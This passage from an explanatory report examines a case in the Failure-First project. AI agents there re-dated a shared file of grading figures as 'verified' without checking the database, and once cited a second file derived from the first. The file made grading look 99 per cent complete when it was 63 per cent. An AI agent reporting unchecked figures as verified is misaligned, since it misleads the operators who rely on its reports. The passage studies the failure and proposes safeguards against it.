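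They also acknowledge that an evaluator accepting only immediate results can be too strict, because it would reject maintenance work, or research that produces results several cycles later. In this deployment, the strictest rules applied only after the outside signals had been flat for a set number of days.

### Figures that agents marked as verified

Failure-First, a research project on AI safety, found a similar problem in its own records. Its agents shared a file of key figures with a "Last verified" date at the top. The file listed how many of the project's test results a language model had graded. When a human operator queried the database directly, the numbers were very different from those in the file.

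| Test results | Shared file | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | 17,311 | 10,944 |
| Ungraded | 220 | 6,342 |
| Total | 17,531 | 17,286 |

The totals differ by only 1.4 per cent, so a check on the total would have found little wrong. But grading appeared from the file to be 99 per cent complete, when it was 63 per cent complete.

Over several sessions, agents had copied the old figure and put a new date on it. In at least one case, an agent "verified" the figure against a second shared file, whose number came from the first. The same process turned a refund into a "verified resolution" in the invented support-desk example, but here it happened in a working project. The agents' instructions may have contributed by telling them not to explore when a direct route existed. That rule saves time but makes a fresh database query look like wasted effort.

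Nobody outside the project has confirmed this account, and its authors could not identify the session that first entered the number, so it is unclear whether the original query was wrong or the figure became wrong later. Failure-First calls the problem a structural property of multi-agent systems, but concedes that this is an inference from one case and from comparisons with human failures, such as the auditing of Enron. It also says that the research informs its commercial services, so it has some interest in presenting the problem as widespread. The narrower claim about this case is more convincing because the operator compared the file with the database it was supposed to describe.

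Failure-First proposes that agents be required to query the database before they renew the date, that a "verified" label expire after a set time, and that a second agent recheck a random sample of the figures. These measures would have stopped agents from passing on the old number. They would not catch a badly written query, which could return the same wrong count to every agent that ran it.
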